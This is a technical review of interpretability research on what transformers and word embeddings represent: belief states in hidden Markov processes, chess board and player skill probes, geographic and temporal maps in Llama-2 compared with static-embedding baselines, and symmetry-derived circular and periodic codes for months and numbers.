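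This is the probability that the process was in A when it emitted the 1. The process may have switched states since, so the forecast probability that it is in A at the next step is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682. The observer repeats both calculations with each new symbol, starting from the latest forecast.

| Symbols so far | Probability that the last one came from A | Forecast that the next one comes from A | Probability that the next one is 1 |
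|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.641 |
| 1, 1 | 0.851 | 0.781 | 0.690 |
| 1, 0 | 0.380 | 0.404 | 0.502 |
| 0, 1 | 0.506 | 0.505 | 0.553 |
| 0, 0 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.390 |

For any number of states, one formula combines the two calculations. Let η be the forecast, written as a row of probabilities. For each symbol x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. The new forecast is

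η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The forecast in the example is not a linear function of the symbols. By the argument used for exclusive-or, a linear function would give the forecasts for "1, 1" and "0, 0" the same total as those for "1, 0" and "0, 1", but the totals are 0.960 and 0.909. Still, the best linear function misses each of the four forecasts by only 0.013, so a linear probe that reads beliefs accurately from a network may be recovering little more than the recent symbols. The forecast is also easy to recover from the output, because the probability of a 1 is always 0.3 plus half the forecast. By the conditions of the first section, this belief is barely learned and not emergent.

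In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) show that beliefs can contain more than a prediction of the next symbol. Their example is a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Suppose an observer starts watching at an unknown point. After "01", the next symbol must be the random bit. After "10", it is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. The chance of a 1 is one half in both cases, but only the observer who saw "01" knows that a 0 and then a 1 will follow the next symbol.

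The minimal summary in the Rayworld experiments is called a causal state. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they imply the same probabilities for every possible future, not just for the next symbol. A belief over hidden states can contain more than the causal state. For example, if two hidden states behaved identically, an observer's uncertainty about which one was active would not affect its predictions. When Othello players choose legal moves at random, the board and the player to move determine the probability of every possible continuation. Shai and colleagues suggest that networks trained on such games represent the board because the belief state is a certainty about the board.

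### A fractal in a triangle

Shai and colleagues used a three-state process called Mess3 to test whether transformers compute beliefs. The process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. Each state has its own symbol, which the process emits 85% of the time when it arrives in that state.

A belief over three states is three numbers that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. Each new symbol moves the point towards one corner, by an amount that depends on where it was. There are three possible points after one symbol, nine after two and 59,049 after ten. Each symbol squeezes a copy of the whole earlier pattern towards its corner, and repetition produces a fractal, a figure made of smaller distorted copies of itself. The theory therefore predicts an intricate shape that is unlikely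 to appear in a network by accident.

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer, with a residual stream of 64 numbers, to predict the next symbol. They ran it on all possible inputs, calculated the exact belief b for each, and used ordinary linear regression to find the map

b ≈ Wa + c

from the final activations a. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal closely.

The fractal appeared gradually during training, so the network's design and random starting weights do not explain it. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and plotted only the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle, so it could not have produced the fractal from unrelated data. They did not try the same regression on the raw symbols.

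For Mess3, each belief is a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, 2026). A network that predicts well has to produce those probabilities anyway, so Shai and colleagues added a process that repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. An observer has to work out the position in the cycle as well as the bits. Many of the 36 possible beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol.

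The researchers could not recover these beliefs from any single layer, but they could from the activations of all the layers joined into one vector. The distances between the recovered beliefs matched the distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore distinguished between histories even when its next prediction did not require it to, which makes these beliefs emergent. The final layer can drop these distinctions because it only has to produce the next prediction.

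Shai and colleagues report the shuffled and held-out tests only for Mess3, so this result has fewer controls, even though joining the layers gives the regression several times as many numbers to use. They do show that the regression error fell along with the network's loss during training. The linear form is itself a finding, because someone else had built a transformer by hand that predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

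### A probe that reads what the network ignores

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the beliefs, but Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did, on the same Mess3 network, in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They shifted the activation so that the probe would decode a different belief, then compared the network's prediction with the one that belief implies. The edits had virtually no effect when they were based on the ordinary regression probe, even though that probe decoded the beliefs almost perfectly.

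The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each independent direction in which the activations vary, the probe's weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance of that direction with the belief, σ² is the variance along it, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets λ to 0. A direction along which the activations hardly vary then gets a huge weight if it has even a slight covariance with the belief. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight. A minute nudge along it is enough to change the probe's reading, and the rest of the network does not respond.

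With a small penalty, the probe's error in reading beliefs was about 40 times larger, but the error of the edited predictions fell from 0.214 to 0.002. The new directions were also close to those found by distributed alignment search, which trains its map on the effects of edits. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty's size by how well the edits worked, but they fitted each candidate probe only to read beliefs. Testing the probes' readings on new inputs would not have shown that the first probe's edits worked poorly, because it still read beliefs better than the second.

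The network therefore uses a slightly distorted belief, probably because its last layer produces scores, which are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, while the beliefs are linear in the probabilities themselves. The edits are also limited as evidence because they were made just before the network turns its activations into scores, and in Mess3, changing the belief at that point amounts to changing the prediction. Edits would be more informative on processes whose beliefs contain more information than the next prediction. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which studies transformers trained on interacting agents, reports that inserting the belief from a different history closed about 98% of the gap to the prediction for that history, although this did not work for every process.

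### Adding up the evidence

Bayes's rule must be applied to the symbols in order, because each symbol's effect depends on the belief before it. An attention head instead adds up contributions from all earlier positions at once. In a one-layer network, each contribution can depend only on the symbol at its position and how far back that position is.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a head should compute. It starts from the long-run probabilities of the states, π, and adds a separate correction for each symbol z at position s:

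π + Σₛ [ P(state now | zₛ) − π ].

Each correction is what an observer would conclude from that symbol alone. It is smaller for symbols further back, because the process may have changed state since then. In Mess3, it is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, where x is the probability of moving to any given other state.

The two-state example shows how this differs from Bayes's rule. There the corrections shrink by a factor of 0.8 per step.

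| Symbols so far | Exact forecast | Sum of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| 1, 0 | 0.404 | 0.423 |
| 0, 0 | 0.179 | 0.100 |
| 1, 1 | 0.781 | 0.827 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.841 | 1.037 |

The sum is too extreme when the symbols agree, because each correction is made independently of the others. After four 1s, the sum falls outside the range from 0 to 1, so it can't be a probability.

Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on versions of Mess3 with different probabilities. After the attention step, the activations formed a fractal that matched the sum of corrections rather than the fractal of beliefs. The match was closest when the symbols were only moderately informative. The attention weights shrank with distance at the predicted rate. The layer of hidden units after attention then stretched and compressed this shape into the fractal of beliefs. How the units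 do this remains unexplained.

The theory also correctly predicted when one attention head would fail. When x is above one third, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so the corrections should alternate in sign with distance. One head cannot produce this alternation because attention weights cannot be negative. Networks with one head formed an incomplete version of the beliefs and predicted worse. In networks with two heads, the heads wrote in opposite directions, which allowed corrections of both signs.

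These fractals are less vulnerable to the problem with Emneby and colleagues' first probe. Piotrowski and colleagues found them by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most without using the true beliefs. But the sum of corrections is a linear function of the symbols, so a linear probe on the raw input could recover the first fractal too. By that standard, only the bending done by the hidden units counts as learned.

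### The strength of a chess player

Chess games contain both kinds of latent variable, since the moves determine the board but only give evidence about how good the players are. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in the text of 16 million online games. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 games that it played, each game differed from every training game by the tenth turn, so the network was not just repeating memorized games.

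Karvonen trained linear probes to identify which of the six kinds of piece, if any, stood on each square and whose it was. For skill, he used the players' Elo ratings, which are calculated from their past results. He trained a probe on activations from turns 25 to 35 to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050.

| Network | Squares correct | Skill correct |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
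| 16 layers, untrained | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 8 layers, untrained | 75.0% | 70.2% |

Training clearly made both variables easier to read from the network. The untrained networks' scores for skill suggest that the text of a game contains some information about skill, but Karvonen did not run the probes on the text itself. Training improved predictions of the exact rating less, reducing the average error from 215 points to 150, partly because most players in the data had similar ratings. The probe returns only a best guess, so the experiment does not show whether the network computes a full set of probabilities.

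To edit the board, Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on its square. He then had the network generate moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. The edit raised the share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0%. Not moving the deleted piece could explain most of this increase. But only 85.4% of the moves generated after the edit were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% were legal only if the piece was gone, such as moves onto the vacated square.

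For skill, he averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for weak players, and used the difference as a "skill vector". The networks then played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program. Some games began with 20 random moves.

| Network and start | Win rate, no edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
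| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

General damage to the network could explain the lower win rates, although over 98% of moves stayed legal. But it would not explain the improvement after random openings. Karvonen's explanation is that a network trained to predict people's moves continues a badly played game badly. His skill probe supports this, classifying 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as played by weak players.

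That classification was wrong about how the moves arose, since no weak player had made them, but it was reasonable given the evidence. It comes close to misrepresentation, which Millière and Buckner require of a genuine representation. Skill was also much easier to edit than the corner preference in Baldwin's Othello games, which Baldwin could read with a probe but could not reverse.

### What a window of observations already contains

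A pendulum's state consists of its angle and its speed. One photograph shows only the angle, but two taken in quick succession also show which way the pendulum is moving and how fast. Takens's theorem, from the first section, extends this to any system that follows a fixed, smooth rule. The theorem uses 2n + 1 readings for a system with n variables, which means five readings of the angle for the pendulum. Different states produce different sets of readings, and similar states produce similar ones.

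This is why Li and colleagues warn that a full state inside a network may be little more than a copy of recent readings. But the theorem allows the reconstructed state to be a distorted version of the true one, so the speed may be a complicated nonlinear function of the readings. A network that makes the speed a linear function of its activations has added usable information, even though the window of readings already determined the speed.

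No window can determine the hidden state of a noisy process, but a short one may come close to determining the belief. In the two-state example, the forecast after four 0s and four 1s is 0.798. An observer who saw only the four 1s would forecast 0.841. This difference changes the predicted probability of another 1 by only 0.02.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, included a comparison with the raw input, which the fractal experiment did not. He trained two-layer transformers on four-state processes that varied in how clearly their symbols revealed the state, and fitted linear probes for the beliefs. The table gives each probe's error as its divergence from the exact belief.

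| How clearly the symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The probes explained 92.5% of the variance in the easiest case, but training made no reliable difference, and probes on the last four symbols did at least as well as probes on the trained network. Training stopped once a network came within 0.02 nats of the best possible loss. When the symbols reveal little, a network could reach that target while barely using the history, so longer training might have produced better beliefs.

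These results could suggest that the networks only summarise recent symbols and have no beliefs. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-layer transformer trained on a three-state process this way, calling it a finite-window predictor. The transformer's attention went mostly to a few recent symbols, and its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight. Piotrowski and colleagues' sum of corrections is also a weighted sum of recent symbols. Although the two groups studied different processes, they seem to be describing much the same operation, with Dai and Gao's group using input statistics and Piotrowski's using beliefs.

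The two descriptions can both be correct, because a belief is a summary of input statistics. Dai and colleagues prove that the best forecast from a window of symbols is a linear function of a list with one entry for every possible window. If the window holds eight symbols and each symbol can be one of three kinds, the list has 6,561 entries. A belief over three hidden states reduces the information that matters for the forecast to two independent numbers, since the three probabilities must sum to one. The statistics determine what those numbers should be, but a network still has to compute them from each new sequence.

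How much computation the belief requires depends on the process. When a weighted sum of recent symbols is nearly right, as in the two-state example, the network needs to compute little beyond that sum. In the process with two random bits and their exclusive-or, no single earlier symbol is correlated with the next one, so a weighted sum is useless for prediction. The evidence that the network computes a belief is therefore much stronger for this process, even though the controls are weaker.

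Balcells and colleagues looked for beliefs in six ready-made language models with up to 9 billion weights. They gave each model 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov processes, with no explanation. Linear probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in the beliefs at the best layer. In Mess3, where beliefs and next-symbol probabilities are linearly equivalent, the probes found no information beyond those probabilities. In the other processes, they found roughly as much additional information as the theory predicted. Replacing the belief in the activations with an unrelated one made the model's predictions much worse, while inserting the right one left them about as good as before.

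For most processes, the main model predicted about as well as an ideal observer who remembers only the last three to five symbols, even though its activations usually contained enough information to predict better.

Ordinary text has no known hidden process, so *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) creates natural-looking documents in which a hidden variable with eight states influences the wording. A linear probe on a model trained on these documents explained 49% of the variance in beliefs about the hidden state. It picked the true state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer.

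## Calendars, numbers and maps: how much is already in word statistics

A network has to estimate a chess player's skill anew from each list of moves. But the latitude of Paris is the same in every text, so a language model can learn it in training and retrieve it whenever the name comes up. The name doesn't state a latitude, but the training text contains plenty of indirect evidence about it, because writers tend to mention Paris together with other French places. A system that only records which words occur near each other might therefore end up with a rough map.

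### A map in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They ran almost 40,000 place names through each model, recorded the activation at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for three sets of dates. The table gives the share of variance explained (R²) for names not used to train the probes.

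| Dataset | 7 billion weights, linear probe | 70 billion, linear probe | 70 billion, probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Releases of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
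| Newspaper headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves pointed out that a probe could produce such a map by itself. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country and represents nothing else about location. A probe could learn each country's average latitude and longitude from its training examples and assign them to that country's direction. It would put every French town in the middle of France, but the map would still look roughly right at world scale.

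To test this, they left out one country at a time when training the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so guessing gives 0.5. With the largest model, the average error for a country's places rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe was not trained on that country. Leaving out a borough of New York raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, close to guessing. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119.

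The probes tended to put an unseen country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, which the probe converts into degrees. They concede that the model could instead have a hierarchy of membership features that don't follow national borders. They also found single neurons that track location or date and ran some basic interventions on them, but the probes alone don't show that the model uses the locations they decode.

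### The same map from word counts

A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, based on which words occur near it in a large body of text. The vector for a name of several words is the average of those words' vectors. No network processes the name, so these vectors are a good baseline for how much of the map can be recovered from co-occurrence alone.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran this baseline on the original places and historical figures. GloVe and Word2Vec in the table are widely used static embeddings. The last row shows a predictor that is given only each place's true country, or each person's true century of death, and outputs the average for that group.

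| Source of the prediction | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| True country or century | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Static vectors therefore explain about half the variance. Barenholtz also looked for words whose vectors resemble those of place names in one part of the world. Eastern place names were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones were closer to "ucla" and "purdue". None of these words specifies a longitude, but a probe can combine thousands of such associations to estimate longitude.

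The language models do improve on static embeddings. When Barenholtz averaged Llama-2's own input vectors over all the tokens of a name, the probe reached only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as with static embeddings, so the rise to 0.88 happens inside the network. Part of what the network does is identify what the name refers to, since the average of the vectors for "Columbia" and "University" is a poor guide to the location of a particular university in New York.

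To separate this from the rest, Barenholtz used static vectors for Wikipedia articles instead of words. For names that have an article vector, R² was 0.79 for both coordinates, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2, and 0.80 for year of death, compared with 0.82. The comparison favors the article vectors, because each is already tied to a specific place or person and they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Barenholtz presents the result as an existence proof. The R² values also make the two maps look more alike than they are. The median error was 758 km for Llama-2 and 2,448 km for the article vectors.

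He concludes that the language models do better mainly because they get the country or century right more often, which richer word associations would help with. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, no method could put people in order (0.12 at best).

Llama-2's activations probably contain more geographic information than these correlations indicate. Almost all the variance in the dataset lies between countries, so training a probe to minimise its total error does little to make it order places correctly within them. When Barenholtz removed country membership from the activations and trained a new probe on the remainder, the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. These correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39 when Barenholtz also removed whatever the static vectors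 could predict beyond country membership, so static associations account for only part of the order. Gurnee and Tegmark's results for the United States, which Barenholtz didn't reanalyse, also suggest that Llama-2 encodes location within countries. Their R² of 0.80 to 0.86 would be impossible if the activations encoded only each place's country, though encoding its state could explain much of the result.

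The hardest test left out a whole continent. Every method then did worse than always guessing the average of the true coordinates. When a whole period of history was left out, the two language models still did slightly better than the word vectors (R² of 0.11 and 0.19, compared with −0.16 and −0.11).

Barenholtz applied the same baseline to claims that language models represent pain and emotions, with similar results. Static vectors could tell descriptions of pain from matched control sentences, although less well than language models could. The baseline is also relevant to newer work such as *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026). Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues draw an axis from early to late texts in the output of commercial embedding models and find that other texts line up along it in roughly chronological order. They take this as a further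 sign that the representations reflect the real world. Their comparison with axes drawn from randomly chosen texts is a good control for noise, but it cannot rule out that the order comes from vocabulary.

### Why the months form a circle

Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. A circle is convenient for calendar arithmetic, such as working out what comes five months after November, but *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that the circles would appear even if nobody ever asked a model to do such arithmetic.

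Let Pᵢ be how often word i occurs, and Pᵢⱼ how often words i and j occur near each other. Their table of co-occurrence has the entries

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ) ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ).

An entry in the table is positive if the two words appear together more often than chance would predict, and zero if they are unrelated. Earlier work by Karkada and others had shown that Word2Vec-type embeddings approximately learn the table's leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table. The scaling factor is called the eigenvalue, and the larger it is, the more of the table the eigenvector accounts for.

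Suppose that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February appear together as often as June and July. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and find that it describes Wikipedia well. The four seasons are enough to show the consequence, using invented co-occurrence values of 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbours and 0.2 for opposites.

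| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant. Its eigenvectors are always waves:

| Eigenvector | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
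|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Cosine, one cycle | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sine, one cycle | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Cosine, two cycles | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |

To check the cosine, we can multiply its entries by those in the row for spring and add the products: 1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 = 0.8, which is 0.8 times the cosine's entry for spring. The other rows work the same way.

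The constant eigenvector has the same value for every season, so it doesn't distinguish them. The next two eigenvectors give spring the coordinates (1, 0), summer (0, 1), autumn (−1, 0) and winter (0, −1), four evenly spaced points on a circle in calendar order. The last eigenvector raises spring and autumn and lowers summer and winter, bending the circle into a saddle. An embedding scales each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, so the circle is larger than the bend.

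The circle doesn't depend on the exact numbers 0.4 and 0.2, which only set its size. Moving every season along by one leaves the table unchanged, and waves are the patterns that this move shifts without changing their shape. The same argument for twelve months gives waves with one cycle a year, two cycles a year and so on. As long as co-occurrence falls off smoothly with the interval between months, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so a two-dimensional plot of the months shows a circle.

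Years don't repeat in a cycle, so the theory predicts an open curve for them, again made of waves. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in Gemma 2, a language model with about 2 billion weights. The slowest waves also appeared across a map of the 48 contiguous American states. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted curves directly to Llama-2's activations for Gurnee and Tegmark's songs, films and books, and likewise found that release dates lie along a curve.

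A linear probe can recover the year from a curve that winds through many dimensions because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series. Adding faster waves improves the approximation. A sum fitted to one stretch of the line may not continue correctly beyond it, which may be one reason why probes fail on continents left out of their training data.

The theory applies strictly only to word embeddings. For language models, the evidence is that their representations have matching shapes. The two differ on "May", because a static embedding has to give the month and the verb the same vector, which pulls it off the circle. In Gemma, when the prompt makes clear that the month is meant, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer. The circle might come from word statistics, but the model has to compute from the input that this particular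 "May" belongs on it.

### Months that never meet

To test whether counts of months near other months produce the circle, Karkada and colleagues set every entry for a pair of months in the table of counts to the value for unrelated words. They summarise this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, although they edited the counts directly. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the counts they had replaced.

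Other words also carry the information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In the example of the seasons, suppose we replace all sixteen entries for pairs of seasons with zeros and add four words, such as "blossom", "beach", "harvest" and "snow", which relate to the seasons and to each other exactly as the seasons originally related to each other. The three leading eigenvectors of the resulting eight-word table are again a constant, a cosine and a sine. They put the seasons on a circle about two thirds as large as before, even though the entries for pairs of seasons are all zero.

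Karkada and colleagues express this with a latent variable t, the time of year. Each seasonal word i has its own peak tᵢ and occurs at time t with probability

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. If words depend on each other only through the time of year, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)),

where K depends only on g. Translation symmetry then follows without a separate assumption. The leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while the months account for only 12 × 12 = 144 entries, so in a large vocabulary deleting those entries makes little difference.

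With the counts between months still removed, a much smaller vocabulary of ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extends the argument from circles to other symmetries. It proves that if a group of transformations leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged, the embedding consists of entries from that group's basic representations, the same matrices that turn up in networks trained to combine group elements. Those networks learn the group because it is their task, whereas here the group describes a regularity in the text.

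Their most convincing example is music. The set of 24 major and minor chords stays the same when every chord moves up by the same interval, or when inversion swaps major and minor. In 371 chorales by Bach, a table with exactly this symmetry accounts for 82% of the variance in how often chords occur near each other. The theory predicts that the chord embeddings form two interleaved rings, one of major and one of minor chords, in the order of the circle of fifths. The embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. A small transformer trained on chord sequences had the same rings.

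The evidence about stars is weaker. Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich found that language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches the real sky. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the theory predicts the equivalent of waves on a sphere, the slowest three of which are the coordinates of each point. Storan and colleagues found these patterns, slowest first, in five of seven models. But they didn't have the models' training text, so they used similarities between activations in place of co-occurrence counts. Their result shows that the activations depend on angles in the sky, but not that co-occurrence is the reason.

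For that, they used astronomy books. The stars' embeddings from four observing guides matched the true sky with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled stars and 0.92 for the best-studied language model. They had chosen these guides from 24 books because the guides' word counts correlated with real star positions, so some agreement was expected, although only about one book in 24 should pass such a test by chance. From simulations, they estimate that matching the language model would take 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind. Word counts from a general sample of Wikipedia 130 times as long as the guides showed no trace of the sky, because the stars' names mostly have other meanings there.

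### The last digit of a number

Models' vectors for numbers are periodic too. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, decomposed the vectors for the tokens 0 to 999 into waves along the number line. Every system they examined, from GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 to GloVe, had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Counts of each number in the training text had the same peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others, and round numbers come at regular intervals.

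A peak at period 10 does not guarantee that a linear probe can read a number's last digit from a model. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens, then tested linear probes on numbers that the probes had not seen. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, on which 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For the last digit, the transformer's probe scored 85. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time, had an even larger peak at period 10, but its probe scored no better than guessing. Probes on classical embeddings scored in between, with 29 for Word2Vec.

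A code with one dimension shows how the peak can exist without the digit being readable. Write each number as 10m + r, so that r is its last digit and m is the rest, and give it the value

e = A·r + B·m.

With A = 1 and B = 0.001, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 get the values 3, 3.001 and 3.002. All numbers ending in 3 lie between 3 and 3.1, well away from those ending in 4, so a probe can read the last digit perfectly. If B is 1 instead, the numbers 3, 12, 21 and 30 all get the value 3. The 1,000 numbers then share only 109 values, and numbers with the same value all end in different digits. A probe can therefore be right about at most one number per value, or 10.9% of the numbers, compared with 10% for guessing.

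The peak at period 10 is the same in both cases. Its size depends only on the average value for each last digit, and these averages are one unit apart whatever B is. A probe also needs numbers that share a last digit to lie close together compared with the distance between groups. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak is necessary for reading the remainder, but that a peak of any size can coexist with a probe that barely beats guessing. Their proof is a fair warning about studies that infer arithmetic from peaks alone. It matters less for the modular addition networks, because researchers also removed the periodic directions from those networks and found that they then gave wrong answers.

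Fu and colleagues then trained the transformer on altered versions of the text to find out where the readable digits come from.

| Change to the training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| Sequences cut to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers in each sequence | 53.0 |
| One number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Sequences cut to two tokens | 40.6 |
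| Numbers exchanged with those of another text | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | about 0 |

The peaks survived all of these changes, even the last, which keeps only how often each number occurs. Reading the digit requires more than these frequencies. The score fell to 28.8 when the numbers came from a different text, so it helps to know which words a number goes with. Seeing numbers next to other numbers and seeing more of the context also help. These signals overlap, and no single one accounts for the full score.

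The design of the network also matters. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward to its output, was enough to make the digit readable in the LSTM. Probes could tell even from odd numbers (96.1) and did moderately well at remainders after division by 5 (63.5), but they were close to guessing for 3, 7 and 9, so the model has learned more about decimal notation than about divisibility.

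### Codes that arithmetic requires

None of this shows that a model uses its periodic code. As evidence that models do use it, Fu and colleagues cite Tianyi Zhou and colleagues (2024) and Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025), who traced periodic features into the parts of pretrained language models that carry out addition. A model can add angles on a circle of period 10, as the modular addition networks do. This gives the last digit of the sum but not its size, so the model has to combine that digit with other information.

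Fu and colleagues' own evidence is less direct. They trained two of their models further on sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers, and the one first trained on ordinary text improved much faster than the one first trained on random numbers. A readable code could explain the difference, but the two models must differ in many other ways.

They also trained transformers only on addition, where word statistics play no part. The outcome depended on how the model received its numbers. Llama 3's usual scheme splits long numbers into blocks of three digits. To add 734,512 and 481,903, the model has to compute 512 + 903 = 1,415 for the last block, write 415 and carry 1. Each block of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, and 2, 5 and 10 divide 1,000, so a code with those periods is useful. Models trained on such sums developed the peaks, and probes could read the remainders almost perfectly.

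Models trained only on sums below 1,000 never have to do this, because each number is a single token and the total never wraps round. Their codes varied with the random starting weights and the training method, and the remainders were nearly unreadable. When the researchers wrote the numbers in base 15 instead of base 10, only the remainders for 3, 5 and 15 were readable.

A language model can therefore learn the same code either as a by-product of how people write numbers in text or by training on multi-digit addition. A network that learns it from addition has learned something the task needs, as in modular addition. There is also good evidence that training on text produces a usable code, but the peaks that first drew attention to the code are already present in the word counts.

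### Counts of what?

The statistical account suggests that word statistics can give rise to representations that reflect the real world, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark framed their study as a choice between such representations and an enormous collection of superficial statistics. "Ski" and "December" occur together because it snows in December. In Karkada and colleagues' model, the time of year determines how often words occur together, and the embedding recovers the time of year from those counts. The resulting circle represents the calendar correctly even though it is derived from counts, just as a map can be correct when it is derived from a surveyor's measurements. Barenholtz claims that decoding alone cannot distinguish an internal model of the world from word associations, but he, too, says that his results don't show that language models lack such internal models.

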